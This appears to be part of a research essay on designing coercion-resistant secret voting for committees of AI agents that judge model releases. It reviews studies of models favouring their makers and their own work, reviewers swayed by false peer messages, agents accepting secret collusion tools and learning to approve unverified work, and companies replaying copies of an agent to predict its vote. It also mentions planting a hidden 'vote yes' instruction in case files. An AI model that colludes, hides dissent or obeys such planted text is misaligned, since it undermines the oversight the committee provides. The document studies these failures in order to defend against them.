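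The ballot's preview of a law's effects also influenced how agents voted. They passed another expulsion law 8% of the time when the preview named its victim, and 55% of the time when the preview showed no effects because the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. The gap remained when voters could read the full program, even though most of them correctly described the expulsion in their own words. A committee should therefore agree on the exact wording of its question before any case arises, and no company with a stake in the answer should write the summary that members read.

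### Loyalty to the maker

Training can bias an agent before anyone puts pressure on it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) looked for one such bias by asking 21 models from seven companies about 206 news stories, each embarrassing to one of those companies. They phrased the requests in 25 ways, from "summarize this" to asking whether the company should change its leadership. Other models scored how favorable each answer was to the company.

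The analysis estimates how much more favorably each company's models treated their own maker, after adjusting for how bad each story was and how mild each model was in general. A partiality score of 1 would mean that the models always gave entirely favorable answers about their maker and entirely unfavorable ones about its rivals, while 0 would mean no difference.

The scores were 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI, and statistically indistinguishable from zero for Alibaba, Meta and Google. The newest models in the study included Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which all predate the current generation. For the four companies whose models showed a measurable bias, the newest models tended to be the least biased. Companies may be reducing the bias, but newer models may also be better at recognizing a test.

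These biases are small, and nobody would notice most of them in a single conversation, but they could still decide a borderline vote. Some may appear as doubt about the evidence. In a keyword count, Anthropic's models questioned whether a story was genuine in 22% of answers about Anthropic and 9% of answers about other companies. This favoritism would be hard to spot on a safety committee because assessors are supposed to question the evidence.

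Finke and Casper found no such bias when they ran the same analysis on the models that judged the answers. Each company's judge rated answers about that company's controversies no differently than the other judges did. This is encouraging because an assessor's work is closer to scoring than to open-ended conversation. But the judges followed a detailed scoring guide, and their decisions would not help or hurt their makers. They also did not know which model had written each answer, whereas a member of the release committee would know whose product was waiting for approval.

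The study measures loyalty to the company that built the model, which may not be the company that deploys it.

### Preference for a model's own work

Judge models show a different bias when they compare answers that include their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practicing physicians. The same models then ranked all the answers to each question from best to worst, without seeing who wrote them. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, all released in 2026.

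A model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. To allow for this, the study compares judges' rankings of the same answer:

bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fourth on average, the model's bias is +2. All eight models had a positive bias, averaging 1.22 places and ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other judges ranked Qwen's answers last on average, so counting how often each model ranked itself first would not have revealed Qwen's bias.

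Showing the models which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on 200 of the questions. Ansari and colleagues therefore think the models are responding to familiar style or reasoning rather than to their own names. Dropping the scoring guide made almost no difference. Physicians had not finished checking the answers when the study appeared, so a model could sometimes have been right to rank its own answer higher, but it's unlikely that each of the eight models is unusually good at judging its own work.

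In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, by contrast, names made models vote for themselves more often. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and models in the earlier one could revise their answers after seeing the others'. Removing names from the safety documents could help in some committees, but an agent might still favor documents that its underlying model had helped write.

A secret ballot does not stop models from favoring their makers or their own work, and it can hide both biases. Researchers detected them by comparing different models' responses to the same material, and someone who saw only the committee's verdicts could not make that comparison.

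### What members see before they vote

In Hu and Qu's experiment, all six reviewers on a panel read the same false message from supposed peers. The message raised the reviewers' average false-alarm rate from 56.5% to 87.5%, and the majority vote made the problem worse, with the panel flagging every harmless item.

The arithmetic is the usual argument for majority voting in reverse. If each of six reviewers wrongly flags a harmless item with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least four do so is

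P = 15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶.

At p = 0.565, the panel errs about 47% of the time, a little less than its average member. At p = 0.875, it errs about 97% of the time, more than its average member. Using each reviewer's own error rate instead of the average, Hu and Qu predicted 44% without the false message and 100% with it, almost exactly the 43% and 100% they observed. Combining votes helps when members are usually right, but it makes an error more likely when most members share it.

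Secret ballots would have changed nothing, because the message affected the reviewers before they voted. A committee therefore has to protect the material its members read as well as their votes. In the release example, one company could do more damage by adding a misleading summary to the shared documents than by bribing a member.

The reviewers were much easier to push toward caution than toward approval. When the message contradicted a reviewer's verdict, the reviewer switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time, but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 16.8% of the time. The GPT-6 and Claude models in Wang's experiment also leaned toward caution when a partner or colleague objected. If release committees behave similarly, it may be easier for a rival to delay a product than for a company to get one released. However, a message from a supposed senior reviewer could push some models toward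 "safe". It changed 99.4% of one small Qwen model's correct "unsafe" verdicts but none of Mistral-7B's.

The six reviewers were fairly small models, mostly from 2024. In a smaller test of OpenAI models, with about 40 harmless items from each dataset, the peer message made GPT-4.1 mini switch to "unsafe" on 8–20% of the items it had judged safe. The newer GPT-5.4 mini switched on 12–58%, so we can't assume that a newer model resists such messages better.

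Telling a model to think independently is not a reliable remedy. In the one model that changed enough verdicts to measure the effect, the instruction restored 44% of them. Hu and Qu suggest giving each reviewer separate material, so that no single message reaches everyone. Members of a release committee need to see the same evidence, but the committee could collect their votes before they see anyone else's conclusions.

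Even irrelevant details of a discussion can give some members more influence. Bito and colleagues showed six models a history in which colleagues kept agreeing with one speaker. Four of the models then followed that speaker more often, and three were more likely to follow a stranger in the same color shirt.

### Agreement that hides disagreement

An agent that joins the majority may not have changed the reasoning behind its original answer. Ni and Zou (2026) tested this in *Silent Dissent* with questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The model first has to identify Spain, a country nobody in the conversation mentions. After the model answers Madrid, three scripted peers all say Rome, and the model answers again.

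Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25%, Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%. Ni and Zou then examined the models' internal activity as they began the new answer, using a method that estimates which words a model is ready to produce. In the first three models, the unspoken "Spain" showed up more often than an unrelated country, even when the model was about to say Rome. Llama showed almost no such trace.

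This means that unanimity after a discussion is poor evidence that the members have persuaded one another. It does not prove that the model still believes its first answer, because the model may just work out "Spain" again from the question while copying the majority's answer.

Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when that answer was hidden. These are small models answering trivia, but the result suggests letting each committee member record a private vote before the discussion and see it again before casting the final one. That record would need as much protection as the ballot, since a company that read it would have a good idea of the final vote.

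### Who accepts a secret advantage

Vote trading requires members willing to make a secret deal. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents the means to cheat in four-player games and recorded whether they accepted. One tool was a private channel to another player, and the other gave both of them secret strategic advice. In the standard wording, they told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to everyone else, and that the agent was free to refuse.

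Ten of the twelve models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, accepted the tools at least 98% of the time. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. However, both often accepted the same tools when a neutral description left out the word "unfair", which a company that wants its agent to collude has no reason to include. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then took the private channel every time and the advice 49% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted under neutral wording.

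A deal also needs a willing partner. GPT-4.1 nearly always accepted the secret advice, but it usually chose Claude as its partner and Claude refused, so only 3% of those alliances formed. One member that refuses can therefore stop some deals, as long as would-be colluders cannot tell in advance who will agree.

Zeng and Rudzicz also studied what agents did with the tools, using four small open-weight models. In one game, players lie about their cards and the next player can challenge them. After two players opened a private channel, they challenged others' claims 30.7% of the time instead of 97.6%, and their average score roughly tripled. About three-quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. A promise between release committee members to approve each other's products would work much like this, although the players in the game could see whether a partner had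 kept its promise.

Warnings made many models less likely to accept the offer. When the offer raised ethical concerns about the tool, the larger open-weight models and the commercial ones accepted it at most 16% of the time. A committee could put such a warning in every member's instructions, but it would also have to stop companies from adding instructions that weaken it.

### Collusion after the reward ends

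*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied whether agents stop colluding once they no longer benefit from it. Two agents check each other's work and may approve it only after seeing a complete log of what the other did. The log is always too long for the message channel, so the rules require them to reject every time. But the work is usually correct, and each agent earns 10 points for a verdict that matches the work's quality. Over several rounds, pairs of agents learn to approve each other's work without the log.

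Cahyono saved each pair's history once this habit had formed, then continued from that point under different conditions. The models were GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with 15 pairs of each.

| Change after the habit formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
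| Each improper approval costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| An audit message also explains the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the share of rounds in which both agents improperly approved. Ending the rewards made little difference to two of the models, and an unexplained penalty did not reliably stop any of them. Naming the violation worked well only on GPT-6-Luna. Erasing both agents' memory ended these joint approvals in every pair.

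Replacing one agent worked less well. When the rewards had ended, the newcomer always followed the rule, but its experienced partner still approved unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. When the rewards continued, newcomers often learned to approve unverified work too. Within five rounds, the practice returned in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna pairs, all 15 DeepSeek pairs and 13 of 15 Gemini pairs.

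"Collusion" is a strong word for some of this behavior, which may be closer to a bad habit that colleagues pick up from each other. The agents broke a rule they could not satisfy, usually to approve work that was correct, and the GPT-6-Luna pairs never made an explicit agreement. When Cahyono let complete logs through the channel and planted faulty work, the agents accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces.

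A release committee could pick up the same habit if its rules required members to check evidence that they never received. Members should be able to see what they are supposed to verify. Clearing their memory before each case would stop them from carrying over habits or deals, but they would also forget what they had learned from earlier mistakes. It also wouldn't stop the deals if the companies kept track of them and reminded their agents at the start of each case.

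### Paying agents to report collusion

Another approach is to make betraying a deal more profitable than keeping it. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed such a scheme for robots and other agents that act in the physical world. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins. An agent that reports collusion receives a reward, and the colluders it identifies pay a penalty. To discourage false accusations, the reporter must put down another deposit, which it loses if the report proves invalid.

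The scheme protects reporters with a ring signature, a cryptographic method that proves a message came from some member of a group without showing which one. A program on a blockchain pays the reward automatically, so even the system's manager does not learn who received it. In simulations and tests with physical agents, the scheme reduced collusion enough that the system performed almost as well as one with no collusion. This result is for rewards, penalties and anonymity together, so we can't infer from it what anonymous reporting would achieve alone.

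The design assumes that agents respond to money and that the manager is honest. The first assumption is doubtful for AI agents because career incentives made the models in Wang's audit experiment less compliant, although those incentives were for someone else. In a committee, the companies would presumably pay the deposits, and they might have agreed to the deal themselves.

Anonymity is also weaker in a small group. If only two members made a deal and one reports it, the other knows who reported it. A ring signature hides the reporter from anyone who sees only the finished message, but not from a company that can read its agent's memory while the agent writes it.

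## Voting protocols that leave the voter no proof

AI agents vote over a network, so they can't use paper ballots and a locked box. Encryption has to hide each vote while leaving enough evidence for others to check the count. Cryptographers have designed many protocols for this, mostly for national elections. They found it much easier to hide a vote from outsiders than to stop voters from proving how they voted.

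### Why encryption leaves a receipt

An election has ballot secrecy if an observer who cannot interact with the voters learns no more about any vote than the published result reveals. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) notes that an election can meet this definition even when a unanimous result reveals every vote.

In most protocols, voters post encrypted votes on a public bulletin board, a list that anyone can read and nobody can erase. A common method is ElGamal encryption, which *Secrecy and Verifiability* illustrates with small numbers. Each calculation in the example keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The private key is 6 and the public key is 8, because 5⁶ leaves a remainder of 8. Real elections use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from the public one.

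To encrypt a vote v, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the voter picks a random number r and posts the pair

(5ʳ, 5ᵛ × 8ʳ).

Suppose a committee member votes yes and picks r = 3. Dividing 5³ = 125 by 23 leaves a remainder of 10, and dividing 5 × 8³ = 2,560 by 23 leaves 7, so the member posts (10, 7). A different r would give a different pair for the same vote, so observers cannot learn to recognize a yes.

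But r also works as a receipt. If the company that runs the agent asks for it, the agent can answer "yes, with r = 3". The company repeats the calculation, gets (10, 7) and finds that pair on the board. The agent can't lie about its vote, because 3 is the only number from 0 to 21 that gives 10 as the first number in the pair, and a no vote with r = 3 would have been (10, 6). *A Scalable Coercion-resistant Blockchain Decision-making Scheme* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that anyone who has the vote and the random number can rerun the voting procedure and compare the output.

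The company can also check the vote without having to ask the agent afterward. It can encrypt a yes vote itself, order the agent to post it, and look for it on the board. Vote buyers did the same thing in chain voting by handing voters a premarked ballot.

Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994), in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, pointed out that all earlier verifiable protocols let voters carry away a receipt, although an ordinary voting booth does not. They called for receipt-freeness, which means that voters cannot prove how they voted even if they want to. But Hirt and Sako (2000), in *Efficient Receipt-Free Voting Based on Homomorphic Encryption*, showed that one of the protocols in the 1994 paper left a receipt. Tatsuaki Okamoto found that his own supposedly receipt-free scheme also left one.

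One way to remove the receipt is to have a counting server add randomness to the ballot. Suppose the server multiplies the pair (10, 7) by an encryption of zero made with its own random number, 6. The ballot becomes (11, 22), which is still a yes, but its r is now 9. The member knows only the 3 and the server only the 6, so neither can open the ballot alone.

*Audit-or-Cast* (Rojjha, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a vote split into sealed shares, one for each of several servers. The voter has no receipt as long as at least one server keeps its random number secret. A voter who suspects a server of altering a share can demand that server's number and check the share. Checking cancels the ballot, and the voter starts again. The server therefore cannot tell in advance which ballots it could alter without being caught.

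### What a coercer can do without a receipt

Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson describe three attacks that still work when voters have no receipts. In a randomization attack, the coercer makes the voter submit randomly composed ballot material, so neither of them knows what the vote will be. An agent that would have voted no then votes yes about half the time. In a forced-abstention attack, the coercer orders the voter to stay away and checks the board to see whether it obeyed. In a simulation attack, the coercer demands the voter's private key and casts the vote itself.

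Coercion resistance means that a voter can defy all of these orders without the coercer finding out. Juels and colleagues define it with a game. A coin flip decides whether the targeted voter submits or resists. A voter who submits hands over the real key and does not vote. A voter who resists hands over a fake key and votes freely with the real one. The coercer may cast ballots with whatever key it received, and after seeing the result it guesses which way the coin fell. Its advantage is

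A = |P(right guess in the real election) − P(right guess from the result alone)|.

The protocol is coercion-resistant if A is small enough to ignore. The definition subtracts what the result itself reveals, because any protocol that publishes the result must reveal that too. In a committee of five, the result can reveal a great deal about how each member voted.

Receipt-freeness does not imply coercion resistance, though *Audit-or-Cast* treats it as if it did. In its protocol, the servers post each ballot on a board next to the voter's number, so a coercer can check whether a voter who was told to abstain did so.

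### One vote, from registration to result

The release committee could run a basic encrypted vote as follows. This version provides ballot secrecy but not receipt-freeness, which the later defenses have to add.

Before the vote, five institutions that run none of the agents create the keys together. Each gets one share of the private key, and nobody ever holds the whole key. Any three of them can decrypt a message together, but two who conspire learn nothing. Requiring all five shares would strengthen secrecy, but it would also let any one institution block the result by refusing to take part.

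A registrar, which could be the overseer, checks that each agent is entitled to its seat and publishes a list of the agents that may vote, with a public key for verifying each one's signature.

Each member then encrypts its vote, signs it and posts it on the board. Everyone can see who has voted and when, but not how. The ballot also carries a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the encrypted number is 0 or 1 without revealing anything more. Without the proof, a member could encrypt a 3 and approve the release on its own. It must also be impossible to turn a ballot into a related one, or a member could copy another's vote and hide the copying.

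| Member | Vote (secret) | Random number (secret) | Posted ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 3 | (10, 7) |
| 2 | yes | 5 | (20, 11) |
| 3 | no | 2 | (2, 18) |
| 4 | no | 7 | (17, 12) |
| 5 | yes | 4 | (4, 10) |

Anyone can now add up the votes without decrypting them or learning anything new. Multiplying the first numbers leaves 14, and multiplying the second numbers leaves 7. The pair (14, 7) encrypts the total, because multiplying powers of 5 adds their exponents.

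Three key holders combine their shares to decrypt (14, 7), which gives 10. Since 10 is the remainder of 5³, three members voted yes and the release passes. Everyone learns the total, and each key holder publishes a proof that it used its share correctly. However, the same three key holders could secretly decrypt individual ballots, and their published proofs would not reveal it. Secrecy therefore depends on choosing institutions that are unlikely to conspire.

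Finally, each member checks that its ballot is on the board, and anyone can repeat the multiplication and check the proofs. This makes the vote universally verifiable, meaning anyone can check that the result follows from the ballots cast.

Some protocols shuffle the ballots instead of adding them. The encrypted ballots pass through a series of servers called a mix network. Each server adds fresh randomness to every ballot, passes the ballots on in a secret new order, and proves that it neither dropped nor changed a vote. The key holders then decrypt the shuffled ballots, so everyone sees the individual votes but not whose they are. To trace a vote back to its voter, someone would need the secret order from every server. Shuffling is useful when votes are rankings or written answers, but a committee voting yes or no needs it only if it must also remove invalid ballots secretly.

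The encrypted ballots stay on the board after the vote, so a company that decrypts them much later could still retaliate. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break ElGamal, so a committee should either use quantum-resistant encryption or restrict access to the board.

### Fake credentials

Juels and colleagues' protocol lets a coerced voter hand over a fake credential. The real credential is a secret random string that the voter receives at registration through a channel the coercer cannot tap. The registrar publishes an encrypted copy beside the voter's name.

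To vote, the voter encrypts the choice and the credential and posts them anonymously. The key holders later discard ballots with faulty proofs and all but one of any ballots that share a credential. They shuffle the remaining ballots and the official list of credentials, then compare the credentials on the ballots with those on the list, using a test that reveals only whether two encrypted values match. They drop every ballot whose credential is not on the list and decrypt the votes on the rest.

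A voter under pressure can make up a random string and tell the coercer it is the credential. The coercer can vote with it and see the ballot appear on the board, but that ballot is not counted, and the coercer cannot tell. The voter can still cast a real vote, before or after the coercer votes. Ordering the voter to abstain fails too, because the board does not show who has voted.

The coercer learns how many ballots the count rejected. If a company forced one agent to hand over its credential, and the count then rejected exactly one ballot, the company would know that the credential was fake. The registrar or someone else therefore has to add an unpredictable number of invalid ballots to every vote. Cortier, Gaudry and Yang later found that the protocol also leaks information when people vote more than once. They fixed this leak, but their fix slows the count.

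The defense moves the problem from voting day to registration. In *TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2025), voters register in person in a privacy booth, where a kiosk prints real and fake credentials on paper. Voters have to be sure which credential is real, because a dishonest kiosk could hand out only fakes and keep the real one. They must also be unable to prove to anyone else which one is real.

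The order of printing distinguishes a real credential from a fake one. For a real credential, the kiosk first prints a commitment, the voter then picks an envelope with a random challenge printed on it, and the kiosk prints its answer. A cheating kiosk could not have prepared the right commitment without knowing the challenge. For a fake credential, the voter shows the kiosk the envelope first, so the kiosk can forge a matching commitment and answer. The finished papers look alike, and only the voter saw the order of the steps.

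In a study with 150 participants, 83% created a real credential and cast a mock vote with it. Of those who used a dishonest kiosk after some security training, 47% noticed and reported it. That rate may be good enough for a national election, because if voters noticed independently, a kiosk that cheated ten of them would go undetected about 0.2% of the time. But a single stolen credential can decide a committee vote, and a kiosk that cheated only one member would more likely than not go undetected.

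### Voting again, and the last-minute coercer

Another defense lets people vote several times and counts only the last ballot. A voter who has to vote in front of a coercer can vote again later in private. The board must not reveal that someone has voted again, so some systems add dummy ballots for voters who did nothing. Estonia has used this defense in its online elections, and according to Merino and colleagues, it is the only country to have adopted it. A coercer can defeat the defense by forcing the voter to vote just before voting closes, or by confiscating the voter's identity card until the election is over.

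The Loki protocol of 2024 was meant to solve the last-minute problem without giving voters a long secret to store. A trusted server keeps a record of ballots for each voter, padded with dummy ballots. With each new ballot, the voter sends an encrypted list of the earlier entries that were its own free votes. A voter under coercion sends a false list. The server detects this, posts the coerced ballot anyway, and then secretly adds a fresh copy of the voter's last free vote.

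Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026), in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*, found that a coercer can guess the list. If a record holds two ballots and the voter has voted freely at most once, the list must name the first ballot, the second, or neither, so the coercer needs at most three attempts.

Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias estimated how often this would work using figures from Estonia's 2021 local elections, in which about 95% of online voters voted only once. Because the server is supposed to imitate voters, it would add few dummy ballots, and 84% of records would hold at most two ballots. A coercer with time for three attempts would succeed at least 81% of the time, compared with 27% for a single attempt. A successful guess also locks the voter out, because the server then expects a list that includes the coercer's ballot.

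Loki also failed to protect voters against forced abstention. The server always adds at least one dummy ballot, so if a voter's record contains only one ballot, a coercer can tell that the voter abstained as ordered.

Qiao and colleagues proved a result that applies beyond this one design. If a voter and the server share no secret when voting begins, a coercer who holds the voter's signing key can send any message the voter could use to mark a ballot as genuine, so the server has no way to distinguish them. If a later ballot easily replaces an earlier one, the coercer can vote last. Otherwise, the coercer can vote first, and the voter has to find a way to override that ballot.

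The proof applies to protocols in which the last valid ballot counts and the server evaluates each voter's ballots separately. Qiao and colleagues say this covers all the well-known coercion-resistant designs. Such a protocol can rely either on voters being free from coercion at the very end of voting or on a secret agreed with them beforehand.

Their repaired version, CR-Loki, takes the second course. Each voter receives a random credential at registration and gives coercers a fake one. The server also adds a ballot to every voter's record at every tick of a clock, so that not voting looks the same as voting. The repair requires more trust in the server, which reads the credentials in plain form and could expose any voter. The added load would be small for a committee, though. With five members and one tick a minute, an hour of voting would produce only 300 ballots, plus a matching copy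 of each.

### Cancellation by a trusted helper

Fake credentials and revoting both fail if the coercer learns all of the voter's secrets. In *Votexx*, Chaum, Carback and colleagues (2024) start from the principle that no voting system can then distinguish the coercer from the voter. They conclude that the voter cannot be sure of casting a free vote but can still have the coerced vote canceled.

In VoteXX, a system by Chaum, Carback and colleagues, each voter has one key for voting yes and another for voting no. At registration, an official asks for individual characters from the passphrases behind the keys, to make sure that the voter knows the passphrases and has not registered a coercer's keys. The voter also privately shares the keys with a trusted helper, called a hedgehog.

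After voting closes, the key holders publish a provisional result and lists of the anonymous keys that voted each way. To cancel a yes vote, the helper marks every entry on the yes list with an encrypted flag, which is 1 for that vote and 0 for the others. The helper proves it knows that voter's no key, without revealing which entry it flagged. The key holders then combine the flags from all the helpers and subtract the number of canceled votes. The coercer cannot tell whose vote was canceled or who canceled it.

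This suits the release committee, where a canceled yes has the same effect as a no. Cancellation would not help an agent forced to vote no, since it cannot turn that vote into a yes. But the two-stage result is a problem in such a small group. If the number of yes votes drops from three in the provisional count to two in the final count, a company that forced its agent to vote yes has good reason to suspect a cancellation.

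### What a small committee can use

Some of the complexity of these protocols exists only because national electorates are large. The number of comparisons in Juels and colleagues' protocol grows with the square of the number of voters. If each member casts one ballot, a committee of five needs at most 10 comparisons to find repeated credentials and 25 to check the ballots against the list. A committee of fifteen needs at most 330 in total, while a million voters could require about 1.5 trillion. Much of the later research, including Yin and colleagues' design, aims to avoid this growth, which is not a problem for a small committee, so the committee can use the older, simpler method. It can also do without paper credentials and kiosks if the overseer gives each member its credential directly.

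Other protocols were made for small groups. *Boardroom Voting* (2020) addresses meetings in which voters sit close together, such as a university tenure decision in which 22 people could easily see their neighbors' choices and the marks showed through the folded papers. Its remedy uses no computers. Voters get special folding ballots and "visual secrets", which are easy to remember but hard to describe to somebody else. People meeting in one room can also keep outsiders away and watch one another, which a committee of agents on five companies' servers cannot do.

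*BVOT* (2020) reviews electronic protocols in which the members count the votes themselves and need no separate key holders. Each member hides its vote behind a secret number, called a mask, and the masks multiply to 1. In the arithmetic of the earlier example, three members could have the masks 2, 3 and 4, since their product, 24, leaves a remainder of 1. A member voting no posts its mask, and a member voting yes posts 5 times its mask. If the first and third members vote yes, the three post 10, 3 and 20. The product, 600, leaves a remainder of 2, as does 5², so two members voted yes.

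This scheme is fast and keeps ballots secret, but a member can still prove how it voted by revealing the secret behind its mask. Any member can also spoil the count by not posting, because the other masks then fail to cancel. Unless the protocol adds a safeguard, the last member to post can work out the result before committing to a vote. For a committee under pressure from its members' operators, outside key holders are worth the trouble.

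Hiding who has voted is harder in a small group. Juels and colleagues give the example of a coercer who orders one voter to abstain and knows that the other hundred will all vote. A total of 101 votes then proves that the voter disobeyed. A committee that expects every member to vote has the same problem if it publishes its totals.

### What every defense assumes

All of these defenses require a moment when the coercer is not watching. Juels and colleagues' protocol needs one at registration and another when the voter casts the real vote. Revoting needs one after the coerced ballot, and VoteXX needs one when the voter talks to the helper. Juels and colleagues state that their coercer does not continuously look over the voter's shoulder or monitor the voter's hard drive.

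During that moment, the voter has to use or pass on something that the coercer cannot copy. A credential works only if the coercer cannot tell it from a fake, and a helper works only if the coercer does not also control the helper.

Many of the defenses also need a voter who will mislead the coercer, by inventing a credential or hiding a second vote. A sealed hardware device can reduce the need for deception by picking the random number and never revealing it, so the voter has no receipt to hand over and no need to forge one. But everyone has to trust the device and its maker.

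A company may be able to watch everything an AI agent does on its servers and read every secret the agent holds. An agent trained to be honest might also answer truthfully when the company asks for its credential.

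## A private place for an AI agent to vote

An AI agent makes its choice on a computer, and whoever controls that computer can record every step, whereas a landlord could not see what a tenant was thinking in a voting booth.

The deploying organization usually wrote the agent's prompt, the instructions it reads before its task. The organization keeps logs of what the agent reads and writes, which may include reasoning that reveals the vote before the agent encrypts it. It may also hold the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. With the weights, it can start another copy of the agent at any time. An organization that rents its model from a developer doesn't have the weights, but it can send the same prompt to the same model again. The developer's servers also handle the text.

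A private place to vote can hide the logs and the reasoning. It does nothing about copies that the company runs elsewhere.

### Predicting a vote from copies

Suppose one of the two impatient companies in the release example has the committee's safety file. It gives the file to 100 copies of its agent, and 95 of them vote yes. If the real member runs under the same conditions, the company can predict a yes with about 95% confidence without seeing a ballot. A sample of 100 leaves some error, so the true rate probably lies between 89% and 98%.

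A company that can replay its agent doesn't need the committee's verdicts to learn that the agent votes yes on borderline cases. If it saw only the verdicts, it would need about eleven of them to become 95% sure.

Replay does the most damage before the vote. If only 60 of 100 copies of the agent vote yes, the company can reword the instructions and try again until 95 do. After the vote, the company can no longer change that decision, but it can still use replay to decide whether to retrain the agent, and an occasional wrong prediction hardly matters for that purpose.

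*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies a similar situation, in which one player can pay to run another's source code and learn what it will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers code that uses random numbers. A robot that picks rock, paper or scissors at random loses every round to an opponent that can predict its random numbers. Without those predictions, the opponent learns only that each choice has a one-third chance, which doesn't help it win. Running 100 copies of a committee member also reveals only the odds of each vote, so replay is more useful when the agent gives the same answer more consistently.

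Language models that work as judges are fairly steady. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four of them ten times on the same material, at the setting meant to remove randomness. Verdicts flipped between runs at rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and the test. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 5% overall but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at all. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that, on average, a majority of 11 runs was enough to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability, so a company may need far fewer than 100 copies.

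Most of these tests asked models to compare two chatbot answers, a much shorter task than judging a safety file. Consistency also depends on the randomness setting. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at the lowest setting, but as little as 70% at a higher one.

Replay works worst on close calls, where the copies disagree with one another and the company learns little about the real vote. But the committee should not put much weight on that vote, since the same agent might have voted the other way on a second run.

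### Withholding something the vote depends on

A member's vote can be written as

V = f(M, I, F, X, Z),

where M is the model, I is its instructions, F is the part of the case file that the company has, X is material that only the member sees, and Z is chance. The company can copy M, I and F. Replay therefore fails only to the extent that X or Z changes the vote.

Suppose X is a confidential test that the system has a 60% chance of passing. The member votes yes 95% of the time if the system passes and 10% of the time if it fails. Without the result, the company can predict a yes with a confidence of only

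0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61.

If the member would vote yes 90% of the time even after a failed test, the same calculation gives 0.93. Confidential material protects a vote only if the material could change how the member votes, so holding back a minor appendix gives no protection.

The company can also invent test results and run copies of its agent on them to learn how the agent would respond to any result. If the real result leaks a year later, the company can work out the agent's probable vote. The committee therefore has to keep the material confidential for as long as the company might retaliate.

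Such material is hard to find in the release example, because the five companies share the system and can run most tests themselves. A member could question the system during the session, but copies of that member would probably ask similar questions and get similar answers. Tests that the overseer writes for the occasion, or incident reports that customers supply in confidence, are better candidates. But if the committee has to keep part of the evidence secret, it cannot fully explain a refusal, and the companies that wanted the release cannot respond to evidence they have not seen.

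Hidden randomness also blocks prediction. For example, the committee could have a program secretly flip each vote with some small probability before the count. The table assumes that without this randomness, the company could predict its member's vote perfectly.

| Chance that each vote flips | Company predicts its member's vote correctly | 5–0 verdict reversed | 3–2 verdict reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
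| 5% | 95% | 0.1% | 13% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.9% | 22% |
| 25% | 75% | 10% | 38% |

Reducing the company's confidence to 75% is not worth accepting a one-in-ten chance of releasing a system that all five members judged unsafe.

The order in which an agent reads its documents can have a similar effect. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) had four small models compare 100 pairs of answers. No model changed a verdict when it saw the same pairs again in the same order, but each changed between 19 and 47 verdicts when the two answers in each pair were swapped. A committee that secretly shuffled its documents would make replay harder, but a vote that depends on the shuffle is partly arbitrary. A company could also run copies of the agent on several orders to estimate how likely each vote was. If it has the model's weights, it can also examine the model's internal activity. Given one verdict that would flip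 and one that would not, a simple analysis of this activity in one of the four models could identify which was which about 85% of the time.

### A private session, step by step

The release committee could give each member a private session. The five companies would first agree on a host with no stake in the verdict. The host would then supply a sealed computing environment. While an agent votes, neither its users nor the organization deploying it could read the environment's contents.

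Each company delivers its agent to the host, including the weights and the complete prompt, before anyone knows what the next case will be. The host computes a hash of the package and registers it with the overseer. The company can no longer adjust the agent to suit a particular case, because changing even one word of the prompt would change the hash. Updates have to wait for the next registration date.

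On the day of the vote, the host starts a fresh copy of each agent and sends in the case files, which are encrypted so that only the sealed environment can open them. The files include the confidential material that makes replay unreliable.

Case files can also contain instructions planted to sway the vote. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reports his warning in September 2025 that if an AI system allocates funding, people will plant instructions such as "gimme all the money" wherever it might read them. An impatient company could similarly hide "vote yes" in a test report. Someone without a stake in the verdict has to screen the files before the members see them.

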